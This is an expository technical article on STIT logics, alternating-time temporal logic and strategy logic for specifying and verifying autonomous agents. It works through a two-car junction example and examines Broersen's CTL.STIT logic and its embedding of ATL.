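# STIT logics, ATL and strategy logic for specifying and verifying autonomous agents

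## Background: what happens, what an agent can do, and what it sees to

STIT logics are formal languages for statements about agency. STIT is short for "seeing to it that", and the basic formula means that an agent, by the choice it is making now, guarantees an outcome whatever anyone else chooses. Philosophers of action devised these logics to analyse what it is to do something or to refrain from it. Computer scientists have two other families of logics for systems in which several agents act at once. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses which outcomes a group of agents can guarantee, and strategy logic (SL) adds variables for the agents' strategies. All three could be used to specify requirements for driverless cars, robots and software agents, and to check by algorithm that a design meets them.

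STIT goes back to Brian Chellas, after whom one of its operators is named, and to a series of papers that Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff published in the 1980s. Belnap and Perloff held that every sentence about an action can take the form "agent i sees to it that φ". As Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018) explain in *Action theories*, this amounts to identifying an action with its result. *Agency and obligation* (Horty 1996) notes that STIT's picture of time is that of Arthur Prior's tense logic for an open future. Belnap, Perloff and Ming Xu collected the theory in *Facing the Future* (2001). John Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic*, published the same year, is the usual starting point for work on what agents ought to do.

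### Specification, model checking and satisfiability

Specifying a system means writing down what it must do in a language with an exact meaning, and verifying it means establishing that it does so. Computer scientists usually model the system as a graph of states and transitions and write the requirement as a formula of temporal logic. Amir Pnueli proposed linear-time temporal logic (LTL) for this purpose in 1977. An LTL formula is true or false of a computation, which is an infinite sequence of states, and a system satisfies the formula if all its computations do. LTL therefore cannot express that something is merely possible, as Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman point out in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002). Branching-time logics such as CTL can, because they have the explicit quantifiers "on every computation" and "on some computation".

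When several agents act at once, the next state depends on all their moves together. The standard model of this is a concurrent game structure, which consists of a set of states, a set of moves for each agent in each state, and a rule that gives the next state for every joint move. ATL formulas are interpreted over these structures, and *Reasoning about Strategies* (2016) interprets strategy logic (SL) over them too.

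Two cars make a small example. Cars α and β meet at a junction, and in each round each of them either yields or goes. Both choose at the same time. The joint move determines what happens next:

| | β yields | β goes |
|---|---|---|
| **α yields** | q0: both are still waiting | qβ: β has passed |
| **α goes** | qα: α has passed | qc: the cars have collided |

The encounter starts in q0. If both cars yield, they return to q0 and choose again. The states qα, qβ and qc are final, so neither car has anything left to decide and the state repeats for ever.

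The structure is deterministic, since each joint move has exactly one result. On a real road, a car may brake and still slide into the junction. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014) describes the usual remedy, which is to add an agent whose moves determine the chance outcomes. Here the road could be a third agent, with the moves "grip" and "slip". Yielding then no longer guarantees that α stays out of the junction. A guarantee therefore always holds relative to a model, and the modeller decides what can go wrong in it.

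Model checking is the task of deciding whether a given structure satisfies a given formula. Satisfiability is the task of deciding whether any structure does. Suppose an engineer requires that α be able to guarantee, in the next round, that α and only α passes. A model checker would report that the two-car structure fails this requirement at q0, because β might go as well. The requirement is satisfiable all the same: it holds in a structure where β has no move except yielding. Now suppose the engineer also requires that β be able to guarantee that β and only β passes. No structure satisfies both requirements at once, so redesigning the cars is pointless and the engineer has to change the specification. Model checking finds faults in designs, and satisfiability checking finds contradictions among the requirements. (The two tasks also differ greatly in cost.)

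### Four statements about one car

Which requirements does an engineer need to be able to express? Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, a study of the obligations of self-driving cars, start from four sentences about a car and a change of lanes:

- The car *will* change lanes. This describes what happens, and leaves open whether the car had any part in it. Perhaps it hits a slippery patch.
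- The car *can* change lanes. This describes an ability that the car may never use.
- The car *sees to it that* it changes lanes. This describes agency: the car ensures the outcome.
- The car *ought to* change lanes. This describes an obligation, and the car may fail to meet it.

No two of these are equivalent, but some imply others. Herzig and colleagues list two implications that hold in all the STIT logics. If an agent sees to it that φ, then φ is true, and the agent is able to see to it that φ.

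One case at the junction shows how the first three statements differ. If α goes and β yields, there will be no collision at the next moment. α can guarantee this, since it could yield. But α does not see to it, because when α goes, whether the cars collide depends on β. β sees to it by yielding. Whether α *ought* to have yielded depends on how good or bad the outcomes are, which the table does not record. According to Herzig and colleagues, ATL covers ability and has no notion of actual agency, while STIT has both.

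### Moments, histories and what is settled

STIT theorists model time as a tree of moments. Each moment has a single past but may have many futures, so the tree branches only forwards. A history is one complete branch, which starts at the root and never ends. Many histories can pass through the same moment, and they are the ways the world might go on from there.

The two-car structure unfolds into such a tree. Let m0 be the first moment, with both cars waiting. Three of the four joint moves end the encounter at once and give one history each. Car α passes on hα, car β passes on hβ, and the two collide on hc. The fourth joint move, in which both cars yield, leads to a moment m1 where they are waiting again and the same four joint moves are available, and so on. Infinitely many histories therefore pass through m0. Three end in a final state after each possible number of rounds of waiting, and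 on one further history the cars yield to each other forever.

At m0, "there will be a collision at the next moment" is true on history hc and false on hα, and m0 by itself does not determine which history is the actual one. The solution is to make a formula true or false at a pair of a moment and a history through it, written m/h, where the history fixes which future the formula is about. Broersen, Herzig and Troquard (2006), in *Embedding Alternating-time Temporal Logic in Strategic STIT Logic of Agency*, trace this solution to Prior and to Richmond Thomason.

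Four temporal operators describe what lies ahead along the history h. The versions here assume that time moves in steps, so that every moment on a history has a next one:

- Xφ ("next") is true at m/h when φ is true at the next moment on h.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true when ψ is true now or at some later moment on h, and φ is true at every moment before that.
- Fφ ("eventually") is true when φ is true now or at some later moment on h.
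- Gφ ("always") is true when φ is true now and at every later moment on h.

Conventions for F and G differ slightly. For example, *Cut-free Calculi and Relational Semantics for Temporal STIT Logics* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) excludes the present from both. Discrete time is a restriction, since Belnap's original trees allow time to be continuous, but programs and game structures already run in steps.

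The next operator quantifies over histories. The formula □φ is true at m/h when φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ through m. In that case φ is *settled*, meaning that it is true whatever anyone chooses now or later. Its counterpart ◇φ is true when φ is true at m/h′ for at least one such h′. At m0 both ◇F collision and ◇G ¬collision are true, so it is still open whether the cars will collide. At the moment after α has passed, □G ¬collision is true. Settledness concerns the branches of the tree, not duration, and Broersen (2010), in *CTL.STIT*, warns against the common misreading of "settled" as "true from now on". For example, it may be settled that a car will leave the junction but not when.

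### Seeing to it, and refraining

An agent's choice at a moment narrows down the histories through that moment. STIT represents a choice by the set of histories that it leaves open. The choices available to an agent at m divide the histories through m into sets that do not overlap, and each history belongs to exactly one of them. At m0, α has two choices:

- *Go* leaves open hα and hc.
- *Yield* leaves open hβ and every history through m1.

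If β goes, the possible histories are hβ and hc; if it yields, they are hα and every history through m1. Neither car can select a single history, because the history also depends on the other car's choice and on later rounds.

Write Choice(α, m, h) for the choice of α at m that contains h, that is, for what α is doing at m if h is the actual history. The operator that takes its name from Chellas then has the following truth condition:

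m/h ⊨ [α cstit: φ] if and only if m/h′ ⊨ φ for every h′ in Choice(α, m, h).

An agent sees to it that φ when φ holds on every history that its present choice leaves open. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) describes the same idea as elimination, where the action rules out every world in which φ fails.

Take again the history hα, on which α goes and β yields, and let φ be X ¬collision, which is true on hα. α's choice also leaves open hc, where φ is false, so [α cstit: X ¬collision] is false at m0/hα. β's choice leaves open hα and the histories through m1. On all of these the next state is qα or q0, and there is no collision in either, so [β cstit: X ¬collision] is true at m0/hα. The formula ◇[α cstit: X ¬collision] is also true there, because α could have guaranteed that there would be no collision by yielding, although it did not.

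The Chellas operator has one feature that surprises people. If φ is settled, then φ holds on all histories through m and therefore on all those that α leaves open, whatever α does. So □φ implies [α cstit: φ]. The course notes in Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 9* give the example of rain: if it is settled that it rains, every agent sees to it that it rains. After α has passed, both cars likewise see to it in this sense that there is never a collision, though neither has anything left to do. Horty and Belnap's deliberative operator removes such cases by a second clause:

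m/h ⊨ [α dstit: φ] if and only if m/h ⊨ [α cstit: φ] and φ is not settled at m.

*Automating Agential Reasoning* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2019) gives the definition as a formula equivalent to [α cstit: φ] ∧ ¬□φ. An agent deliberately sees to φ when its choice guarantees φ and φ might have been false. At m0/hα, β deliberately sees to it that no collision follows, because its choice guarantees this and a collision does follow on hc.

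Because of the extra clause, the deliberative operator does not distribute over "and", as the Bochum notes show. When β yields at m0, it deliberately sees to it that there is no collision now and none at the next moment, because this conjunction is false on hc. It does not deliberately see to it that there is no collision now, since that was settled before it chose. A dstit requirement on a conjunction therefore does not imply the same requirement on each part, whereas a cstit requirement does. Most authors use cstit for calculation and dstit where it matters that the agent made a difference.

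One place where it matters is refraining. A car that does not see to it that it rains has not thereby refrained from making it rain. There are two natural ways to say what is missing. One may require that the agent could have seen to φ, which gives

¬[α dstit: φ] ∧ ◇[α dstit: φ].

Or one may treat refraining as itself something that the agent does, which gives

[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]].

In STIT the two formulas are equivalent. Whether α sees to φ depends only on which choice α makes, so the answer is the same on every history within that choice. If α does not see to φ, its choice therefore guarantees that it does not. The outer dstit adds only that this was not settled, because α would have seen to φ by making some other choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives both accounts of refraining and notes that they coincide in some frameworks, including Horty's, so the equivalence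 may fail under other theories of choice. Chellas's operator would not work here, because an agent that fails to see to φ in his sense also sees to it that it fails, and everyone would always be refraining from making it rain. The deliberative operator also gives two laws that sound right. An agent is able to do something exactly if it is able to refrain from it, and refraining from refraining is doing.

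With these definitions the four joint moves at m0 come out as follows, for the outcome "no collision at the next moment":

| Joint move | Is there a collision? | Does α see to it that there is none? | Does β? |
|---|---|---|---|
| both yield | no | yes | yes |
| α goes, β yields | no | no, α refrains | yes |
| α yields, β goes | no | yes | no, β refrains |
| both go | yes | no, α refrains | no, β refrains |

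The answers are the same for cstit and dstit, because nothing about the next state is settled at m0. In the first row, both cars see to it that there is no collision, although either could have gone without causing one. To see to an outcome, an agent must make a choice that is sufficient for it, but the choice need not be necessary. This suits an engineer who wants a guarantee, but it is less obviously suitable for deciding who deserves credit.

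### Three conditions on choices

STIT theorists impose conditions on how histories can be divided into choices, since not every division makes sense. Three of these conditions appear in almost all versions of STIT that include time and groups.

The first is independence of agents, which requires that whichever of its available choices each agent makes at a given moment, the chosen sets have at least one history in common. No agent's choice can therefore deprive another agent of a choice at the same moment. The Bochum notes illustrate a failure of independence with an example in which Tim sees to it that he dances with Tom. It seems that Tom cannot then, at the same moment, see to it that he does not dance with Tim.

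Independence restricts what may count as a choice. Herzig and colleagues discuss two people at a door too narrow for both. Each can enter only if the other stands still, so "entering" violates independence, while "trying to enter" respects it. The same applies to the cars at the junction. If their moves were "pass" and "stay", there would be no history in which both cars pass, and the model would violate independence. With "go" and "yield", there is a history in which both cars go, and they collide. A STIT model of a robot must therefore describe its actions as attempts or commands, whose outcomes depend on the rest of the world.

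By independence, the contradictory specification from the beginning has no model. Suppose α had a choice that guaranteed that only α passes, and β had a choice that guaranteed that only β passes. Some history would then lie in both choices, and on that history only α would pass and only β would pass, which is impossible. More generally, two different agents can never, at the same moment, be able to guarantee outcomes that contradict each other.

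The other consequence is that if α sees to it that β sees to it that φ, then φ was already settled. For the proof, take any history h′ through the moment. By independence, some history h″ lies both in α's actual choice and in the choice of β that contains h′. By assumption, β sees to φ on h″, so φ is true throughout that choice of β, including at h′. Since h′ was arbitrary, φ is settled. No car can therefore make another car do anything in the instantaneous sense of "seeing to it". Herzig and colleagues grant that this is counterintuitive, since people do get others to act. But getting others to act takes time, and this law concerns choices made at the same moment.

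The second condition determines what groups can do. A group's choice is the intersection of one choice from each member, so it leaves open only the histories that every member's choice leaves open. The formula [{α, β} cstit: φ] has the same truth condition as before, with the group's choice in place of the individual's. When both cars go, the only history left is hc, so α and β together see to it that they collide. Neither does so alone, because each one's choice leaves open a history on which the other yields. The two cars together can also guarantee that α passes next, which α alone cannot do. A group guarantees whatever any of its members guarantees, but the converse does not hold in general.

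The third condition is called "no choice between undivided histories". If two histories still run together at some later moment, no agent can choose between them now. For example, on one history the cars wait one round and then α passes, and on another they wait one round and then β passes. Both histories go through m1, so at m0 any choice of α that contains one must contain the other, and the same holds for β. A car cannot use its present move to settle which way a later round will go. Some authors omit this condition because they do not model time. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) models only moments divided into choices, with no tree, and van Berkel and Lyon point out that a language without temporal operators cannot express the condition.

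### A move and a strategy

No single move by α at m0 guarantees that there is *never* a collision. If α goes, β may go too. If both cars yield, they reach m1, and from m1 there is a history on which both go. By the third condition, α's choice to yield at m0 leaves that history open. So [α cstit: G ¬collision] is false at m0 on every history, and ◇[α cstit: G ¬collision] is false there as well.

Yet α can guarantee safety with a strategy of yielding in every round. In every history that fits this strategy, either β goes at some point and passes, or the two cars wait forever, so they never collide. *CGAAL* (2023), which describes a model checker for ATL, gives a simple definition, in which a player's strategy describes how that player chooses its move in each state. Broersen and colleagues use the broader definition customary in ATL, which lets the move depend on the whole sequence of states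 so far, and remark that the difference does not matter for ATL's operators.

ATL builds the strategy into its operator. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ is true at a state when the group A has a collective strategy, one for each member, that keeps φ true from now on along every path that can result. The operators ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩U work in the same way. A car at this junction can ensure by itself that it never collides, but not that it eventually passes. At q0, ⟨⟨α⟩⟩G ¬collision is true because α can always yield, while ⟨⟨α⟩⟩F α-has-passed is false. If β goes in the first round, α either yields, and β has passed for good, or goes and collides.

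It is harder to say in STIT that α is *actually following* a strategy that guarantees safety. Suppose the history is hβ, in which α yields, β goes, and the encounter ends. This history fits both the strategy "always yield" and the strategy "yield in the first round and go in every later one", because there was no later round. Only the first strategy guarantees that there is never a collision. The choices at a moment partition the histories, so a history determines which choice the agent made. It does not determine which strategy the agent had, because the sets of histories that fit different strategies overlap.

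Horty avoids the difficulty with a single fused operator, which Broersen and colleagues adopt. It holds when *some* strategy available to the agent guarantees φ, so it expresses ability, much as ATL does, and can be evaluated without specifying which strategy the agent is following. Broersen later included the strategies in the evaluation instead. In CTL.STIT, a formula is evaluated relative to a state, a history and a list of strategies, one for each agent. The strategic operator, sstit, then expresses that the strategy an agent is now carrying out guarantees an outcome. If α's strategy in the list is always to yield, [α sstit] G ¬collision is true at q0. If α's strategy is to go from the second round on, the formula is false there, even if β goes at once and both cars drive off unharmed.

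### One model for three logics

So far the two-car example has served both as a game structure and as a tree. A theorem in Boudou and Lorini's *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic* (2018) justifies this. They complain that trees of moments and histories are "unfamiliar and unattractive" to most logicians in artificial intelligence, who work with game structures. They take a language with X, U, □ and a Chellas operator for every group of agents, and interpret its formulas on game structures as well as on trees. A history corresponds to a trace, which is an infinite sequence of states and joint moves. Two traces belong to the same choice of a group if they start in the same state and the group's members make the same first moves on both. They prove that a formula of this language is satisfiable on trees with discrete time if and only if it is satisfiable on non-deterministic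 game structures, in which a joint move may have more than one possible result.

The proof translates game structures into trees and trees into game structures. To turn a game structure into a tree, one replaces each state with a record of how the system reached it, which is a finite sequence of states and joint moves. The state q0 at the start and the state q0 after two rounds of waiting then become different moments. The traces of the old and new structures match exactly, and the same formulas are true on them. The record must include the moves. Otherwise, if two different joint moves led to the same state, histories in which the agents had chosen differently would still be undivided there, which the third condition on choices forbids. Including the moves prevents this by splitting the shared state into two moments. In the other direction, the moments of a tree become the states of a game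 structure, and each choice of an agent at a moment becomes a move with its own name.

STIT, ATL and SL can be compared on the same four states and the same table of moves. At q0, when α goes and β yields, the STIT formula [α cstit: X ¬collision] is false. The ATL formula ⟨⟨α⟩⟩X ¬collision is true, and so is its SL counterpart, which can be read as "there is a strategy x such that for every strategy y, if α plays x and β plays y, no collision follows next". Because the model is shared, when the logics give different answers, the reason is what their formulas mean, not a difference between the philosophers' models and the engineers'.

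The theorem covers non-deterministic structures, but ATL and SL normally assume that a joint move has exactly one result. Under that assumption, all the agents acting together can guarantee any outcome that is possible at the next moment. This fails on trees in general, where a skid may be possible at the next moment although no joint move of the two cars guarantees one. The formula that expresses this situation is satisfiable on trees and on non-deterministic structures, but not on deterministic ones. Broersen and colleagues therefore assume that trees are deterministic when they translate ATL into strategic STIT, and they prove the translation correct under that assumption. The two-car structure is deterministic, so it belongs to both classes. The difference between the classes would matter only when asking whether a formula has any model at all.

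A second difference concerns the history on which the cars wait for ever. In a full tree, as in a game structure, every endless path counts as a history, including this one, so it is not settled at m0 that either car ever moves. Some versions of STIT let the modeller designate a "bundle" of histories as the possible ones and disregard the rest. Rong and Ding use a semantics that, they report, Roberto Ciuni and Lorini proved equivalent to discrete trees with such a bundle. If the bundle omits the endless wait, it is settled at m0 that the encounter will end, but not how or when. The modeller has to decide whether that is a reasonable idealisation before checking any formula.

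## The case for STIT: requirements that mention what agents are actually doing

ATL can express what a group of agents could guarantee, but not which strategy an agent is following now. Broersen designed CTL.STIT to fill this gap because, he argues, many requirements on multi-agent systems depend on what the agents are actually doing.

He sums up the reasoning that ATL supports in the slogan "two can do more than one". Its central law is super-additivity: if group A can ensure φ, and a group B that shares no members with A can ensure ψ, then A and B together can ensure both. At the junction, α can ensure by going that β will not have passed at the next moment, and β can ensure by yielding that there will be no collision. If α goes and β yields, α passes. This reasoning shows who can reach a goal and whose help they need. Broersen bases his case for CTL.STIT on four kinds of requirement that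 need more than this reasoning.

### Truth at a state, a history and a strategy profile

Let q be a state, s a strategy profile (the list of the agents' current strategies) and h a history through q that fits all of them. The main truth condition of CTL.STIT is:

⟨q, h, s⟩ ⊨ [A sstit]φ if and only if ⟨q, h′, s′⟩ ⊨ φ for every profile s′ that gives the members of A the same strategies as s does, where h′ is the history that s′ produces from q.

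Here φ begins with X, G or U, because CTL.STIT allows a temporal operator only directly after an sstit operator. The settledness operator □ is the special case of sstit in which no agent's strategy stays fixed, so □φ is true when φ is true under every profile, and ◇φ is true when φ is true under at least one.

Suppose α's strategy is always to yield, and β's is to yield once and then go. The cars wait for one round and then β passes. At q0 the formula [{α, β} sstit]F β-has-passed is true, but [β sstit]F β-has-passed is false, because α could go instead. Fixing the strategies of all agents leaves only one history, so an operator for all the agents together describes what will happen.

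The translation of ATL is short:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ becomes ◇[A sstit]Xφ,

and G and U work the same way. ATL's single operator thus comes apart into three. The ◇ picks out some profile, the sstit operator keeps A's part of that profile and varies the rest, and X moves one step along the resulting history. Without the ◇, the formula is about what A is doing now.

Since ◇ ranges over all profiles, ◇[A sstit]Xφ has the same truth value under every profile at a given state, so it doesn't depend on what anyone is doing now. An ability should behave this way, but this causes a problem for the first of the four motivations.

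### Assumptions about other components

Engineers often verify a large system in parts, proving that one component behaves correctly on the assumption that the others do. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport studied this method in the 1990s. In Broersen's example, if agent 1 keeps a communication channel running, agents 2 and 3 can negotiate an agreement. Mocha, a model checker for ATL, supports such reasoning, but the user has to build the assumption into the model. Broersen wants to state the assumption in the formula. "We want to do reasoning, not only model checking," he says in *Making strategies more explicit (but not too much)* (2009), a talk on an earlier version of the logic.

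He proposes to write such requirements with the ordinary "if … then" of propositional logic. The "if" part would state what the other component is doing, and the "then" part would be an ability of the kind that ATL already expresses. For the cars, let "β-stays-out" be true in q0 and qα, where β has not entered the junction. The requirement that α can pass if β always yields would then be

[β sstit]G β-stays-out → ◇[α sstit]F α-has-passed.

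This formula is misleading because the ◇ in its second half varies β's strategy along with α's, which discards the assumption in the first half. This leaves only the plain ATL statement that α can pass whatever β does, which is false at q0. The table compares the formula with what an engineer would want to know.

| β's strategy | Is the formula true at q0? | Does α have a strategy that gets it across against this one? |
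|---|---|---|
| always yield | no | yes |
| yield once, then go | yes | yes |
| always go | yes | no |

The formula is false in the one case it was meant for, and it is true in the other two only because its first half is false. Putting □ in front, to require the formula under every profile, does not help. The second half has a constant truth value at q0, so the result is equivalent to ⟨⟨β⟩⟩G β-stays-out → ⟨⟨α⟩⟩F α-has-passed, which ATL can already express.

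CTL.STIT can nevertheless express the requirement. With two agents, the right formula for the second half is

¬[β sstit]G ¬α-has-passed.

The operator [β sstit] keeps β's strategy fixed and varies α's. The formula therefore means that β's present strategy does not rule out α's passing, so some strategy of α's succeeds against it. Its truth values at q0 are those in the last column of the table. The full requirement is

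□([β sstit]G β-stays-out → ¬[β sstit]G ¬α-has-passed),

which is true at q0, since α only has to go.

A third agent complicates matters. If the road can choose between "grip" and "slip", the formula ¬[β sstit]G ¬α-has-passed varies the road's strategy as well as α's, and is true if α could pass with the road's cooperation. To require that α can pass whatever the road does, one needs two nested operators:

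¬[β sstit]¬[{α, β} sstit]F α-has-passed.

The outer part selects a profile in which β's strategy is unchanged. The inner part keeps α's and β's strategies from that profile and varies the road's. If β can slide into the junction even though it yields, this formula is false while the simpler one is still true. *Representing Strategies* (Duijf and Broersen, 2016) interprets the strategic operator on concurrent game structures and allows it before any formula, so its language already includes the nested version.

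The faulty pattern also occurs in a principle that Broersen offers for discussion, which he calls strong super-additivity. It states that if A can ensure φ given that B ensures ψ, and B can ensure ψ given that A ensures φ, then they can ensure both together. He formalises the first assumption as [B sstit]Xψ → ◇[A sstit]Xφ, and the second in the same way with the roles exchanged, and observes that the principle fails in CTL.STIT. The junction provides a counterexample if φ is "α has passed" and ψ is "β has passed". Neither car ensures under any profile that it passes next, so both conditionals are vacuously true, yet the cars cannot both pass. But this refutes only a formalisation that leaves the "given that" condition outside the scope of ◇, so that it does not restrict the ability. It leaves open what follows when two components have been verified against each other's strategies.

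### Abilities that depend on others behaving normally

In ATL, if a group can ensure an outcome, the remaining agents cannot prevent it. Broersen calls this property regularity and finds it too strong for the ordinary sense of "can". We would say that a person can open a door even though somebody on the other side might hold it shut, but in ATL nobody can open a door that another agent is able to hold shut.

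To fix this, Broersen makes the ability conditional on what the others are doing. He remarks that this is perhaps the same argument as the first. It needs the same correction. If a is pushing at the door and b is the only other agent, the formula for "a can open it, as things are" is ¬[b sstit]X ¬open. This formula is true when b's strategy is to leave the door alone and false when it is to hold the door shut.

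The example illustrates what artificial intelligence researchers call the qualification problem, which is that no one can list in advance everything that might prevent an action from succeeding. CTL.STIT can express such conditions, but the engineer still has to find them. For the cars, the engineer can write that β follows the traffic rules, but somebody then has to define which strategies count as following them.

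### Norms that depend on conduct

Some obligations apply only to agents who are doing something. If you drive, you must carry your licence. Broersen stresses that the condition is the driving, since a person who merely sits in the car needs no licence. He proposes to treat the norm with a device of the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who expressed obligations by means of a special proposition for "there is a violation". One way to write the rule is

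□([a sstit]X(driving ∧ ¬licence) → [a sstit]X violation).

So if the agent ensures that it will be driving without a licence, it ensures a violation. Suppose a passenger throws the licence out of the window. The driver is now driving without a licence but did not ensure this, since the passenger might have left the licence alone. Because the formula uses sstit operators, it does not imply that the driver ensured the violation.

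The other example is James Forrester's gentle murderer. It is forbidden to kill, but if you kill, you must kill gently. Broersen uses it as a case where the second norm depends on an act that the first one forbids, and does not formalise it. With a single violation proposition the second norm would have no effect, because anyone who kills is already in violation. One needs a second proposition for the further offence:

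□([a sstit]X killed → [a sstit]X violation₁)

□([a sstit]X(killed ∧ ¬gently) → [a sstit]X violation₂)

A gentle killer then commits the first violation only. (How to derive obligations from the values of outcomes, without violation propositions, is a separate matter.)

ATL can express the requirement in the licence example if each state records recent conduct, so that "driving" is true in exactly those states that an agent reaches by driving. The requirement that no one ever drives without a licence is then ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬(driving ∧ ¬licence), where the empty group can guarantee only what happens whatever the agents do. This finds every violation but does not show who was responsible. Recording conduct in the state does not work for norms about a strategy whose later parts the agent has not yet carried out, such as "if you are going to insist on your right of way, signal now".

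### Solution concepts from game theory

CTL.STIT serves the fourth motivation best. Game theorists define reasonable play by comparing one player's strategy with what the others are playing. A strictly dominating move is best whatever the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Iterated elimination of dominated strategies involves a series of assumptions about what opponents will not do. Broersen points out that each case requires reasoning relative to the other players' moves.

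He does not write out the formulas, but the junction shows that a simple one works. Assume that each car has one goal, to pass, and otherwise does not care what happens. Then α's strategy is a best response to β's if α is going to pass, or if it could not pass against β's strategy anyway. The two cars are in equilibrium when the same holds for both:

([{α, β} sstit]F α-has-passed ∨ [β sstit]G ¬α-has-passed) ∧ ([{α, β} sstit]F β-has-passed ∨ [α sstit]G ¬β-has-passed).

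If α always goes and β always yields, the formula is true at q0, because α passes and β could not have passed against a car that always goes. If both always yield, it is false, because either car could have passed by going. If both always go, they collide, but the formula is true again because neither car could have passed by yielding. The goals do not distinguish a collision from waiting, so an engineer who dislikes this result has to change them.

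ATL cannot express this formula, because at the same state the formula is true under some profiles and false under others. With ◇ in front, it means that the junction has an equilibrium. Putting □ in front of "if the cars are in equilibrium, they do not collide" gives a requirement that the junction does not meet.

### What Broersen proves

Broersen states as a theorem that his translation embeds ATL in CTL.STIT, but he only outlines the proof. For one direction, he lists the axioms of a known complete axiomatisation of ATL and states that their translations are valid. The other direction requires turning every structure that satisfies an ATL formula into one that satisfies its translation, and he leaves readers who know ATL to picture how this is done. In a separate, earlier result, Broersen and colleagues embedded ATL using Horty's fused strategic operator, and Boudou and Lorini note that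 that translation is polynomial.

The theorem needs the assumption that atomic propositions depend only on the state, which the definitions do not include. In ATL, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gp implies p, since "always" covers the present. CTL.STIT allows an atomic proposition to vary with the strategies in play, so p may be "β is yielding". If β is going now but could have yielded throughout, then ◇[β sstit]Gp is true and p is false. Broersen considers adding the assumption, which would remove this counterexample, but decides against it.

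The conditions on strategies also need repair. Broersen treats a strategy as a set of histories and requires that, through every state, exactly one history fits all the strategies in a profile. No branching tree meets this condition, because the profile would need one history through qα and another through qβ, and both would run through q0, where only one is allowed. He evidently intends a profile to determine a single continuation from each state. Duijf and Broersen achieve this by returning to ATL's definition, in which a strategy assigns a move to every finite sequence of states. On their game structures, where atomic propositions depend only on states, the translation of ATL follows directly from the truth conditions, because ◇ quantifies existentially over A's strategies and sstit quantifies over everything the other agents might do.

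Broersen acknowledges that he has no complete axiomatisation of CTL.STIT. He lists some laws that go beyond ATL, for example that whatever a group is ensuring for the next moment, any larger group that includes it is ensuring too. In the 2009 talk he had also presented a fuller logic, G.STRAT, in which the strategic operator may stand alone. He stated there that satisfiability is undecidable for a fragment of G.STRAT without temporal operators when there are three or more agents. He conjectured that CTL.STIT is well behaved because it ties the strategic operator to a temporal one.

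Tying the stit operator to a temporal operator restricts the language less than it appears to. The formula ⊥ U φ, where ⊥ is a contradiction, is true exactly when φ is true now, because ⊥ would have to hold at every moment before φ does, and it never holds. So [A sstit](⊥ U φ) is equivalent to [A sstit]φ, where the stit operator stands alone. CTL.STIT can therefore express the undecidable fragment, and by the talk's theorem the conjecture fails for satisfiability with three or more agents. The same method lets us write the nested formula for three agents in CTL.STIT.

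Later work has not filled the gap. Duijf and Broersen wrote in 2016 that little was known about the properties of their version. Boudou and Lorini make a similar complaint about Broersen and his co-authors' earlier extension of ATL with strategic STIT operators, which had no decidability or complexity results, even for a fragment. They say the scarcity of such results is one reason STIT has been applied little in multi-agent systems.

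### Effects or names

Computer scientists already had a logic of action when they took up STIT. In Vaughan Pratt's dynamic logic, a logic of programs from 1976, the basic formula [a]φ means that φ holds after every execution of the action a. At the junction, "after α yields, there is no collision" has this form. The formula names the action, whereas a STIT formula names the agent and the result but not what the agent did to bring it about.

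Broersen regards the omission as an advantage. With agents in the operator, laws about interaction such as super-additivity become ordinary axioms, which logicians can add or drop. "α is ensuring φ" is an ordinary proposition, so negation, "and" and "if … then" apply to it directly. In dynamic logic, by contrast, it is unclear which action "not yielding" would be, and doing two things at once requires a theory of concurrency. In the talk, he also argues that a planner should commit to details as late as possible, and that naming an action early commits it too soon. Of the thirteen logics of action he compares there, only the four STIT logics can state that an agent is actually performing an action.

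He also claims that nothing is lost. His example is a loop. In dynamic logic, [(a; b)*]φ means that φ holds after any number of repetitions of a followed by b. His counterpart in CTL.STIT is

φ ∧ ◇[A sstit]G(φ → ◇[A sstit]X(a ∧ ◇[A sstit]X(b ∧ φ))),

where a and b now stand for the effects of the two actions. He writes only that the two formulas seem to express the same kind of information, and they are not equivalent. If nobody can perform a, the first formula is true whenever φ is, because there are no repetitions to consider. The second is then false, since it asserts that A can bring about a's effect. Two actions with the same effect also become indistinguishable. If a car can avoid a collision either by braking or by steering onto the pavement, a requirement that mentions only the collision permits both.

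Broersen acknowledges a drawback of leaving out action names. Real programs consist of named operations, so verifying one requires relating the STIT formula to the program's steps. He suggests using STIT for the high-level requirement and dynamic logic for the program, but leaves the theorems connecting the two levels to future research. Concurrent game structures reduce the gap because every transition is labelled with the names of the moves that cause it. If those moves are the controller's commands, a STIT formula that is true on the structure is true of the commands, although somebody still has to derive the structure from the program.

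Describing agents' actual conduct does not require STIT either. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) describes a version of dynamic logic, due to Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, in which each world has at most one successor. Standard dynamic logic has an operator for "a can be performed in such a way that φ is true afterwards". The single-successor version replaces it with an operator for "a is going to be performed, and φ is true afterwards". This operator can express "β is going to yield", with yielding as a named action. But a model with a single future contains no alternatives, so the operator cannot express that β's yielding *ensured* the outcome whatever α did.

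### Putting the names back

Duijf and Broersen put names for moves back into STIT by adding an atomic formula for each move of a group, which is true when the group's present strategy prescribes that move. One can then write [α sstit]G(waiting → α-yields), where the operator names the agent and α-yields names the move. They treat a strategy as a list of rules, each with a condition and an effect, much as people explain strategies to one another. A group performs such a list if its strategy ensures, now and always, that whenever a condition holds, the group ensures the corresponding effect.

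Their analysis shows that a rule about effects determines an agent's move only if the rule's condition applies and exactly one available move complies. Only yielding complies with the rule "when waiting, ensure that there is no collision next", so for α this rule amounts to the command to yield. The rule "when waiting, ensure that you have passed next" gives α nothing to do, because neither of its moves ensures this. If α had two ways of staying back, say braking and reversing, both would comply with the first rule, so the rule would not determine which one to use. Someone who turns a STIT requirement into a controller has to check both conditions.

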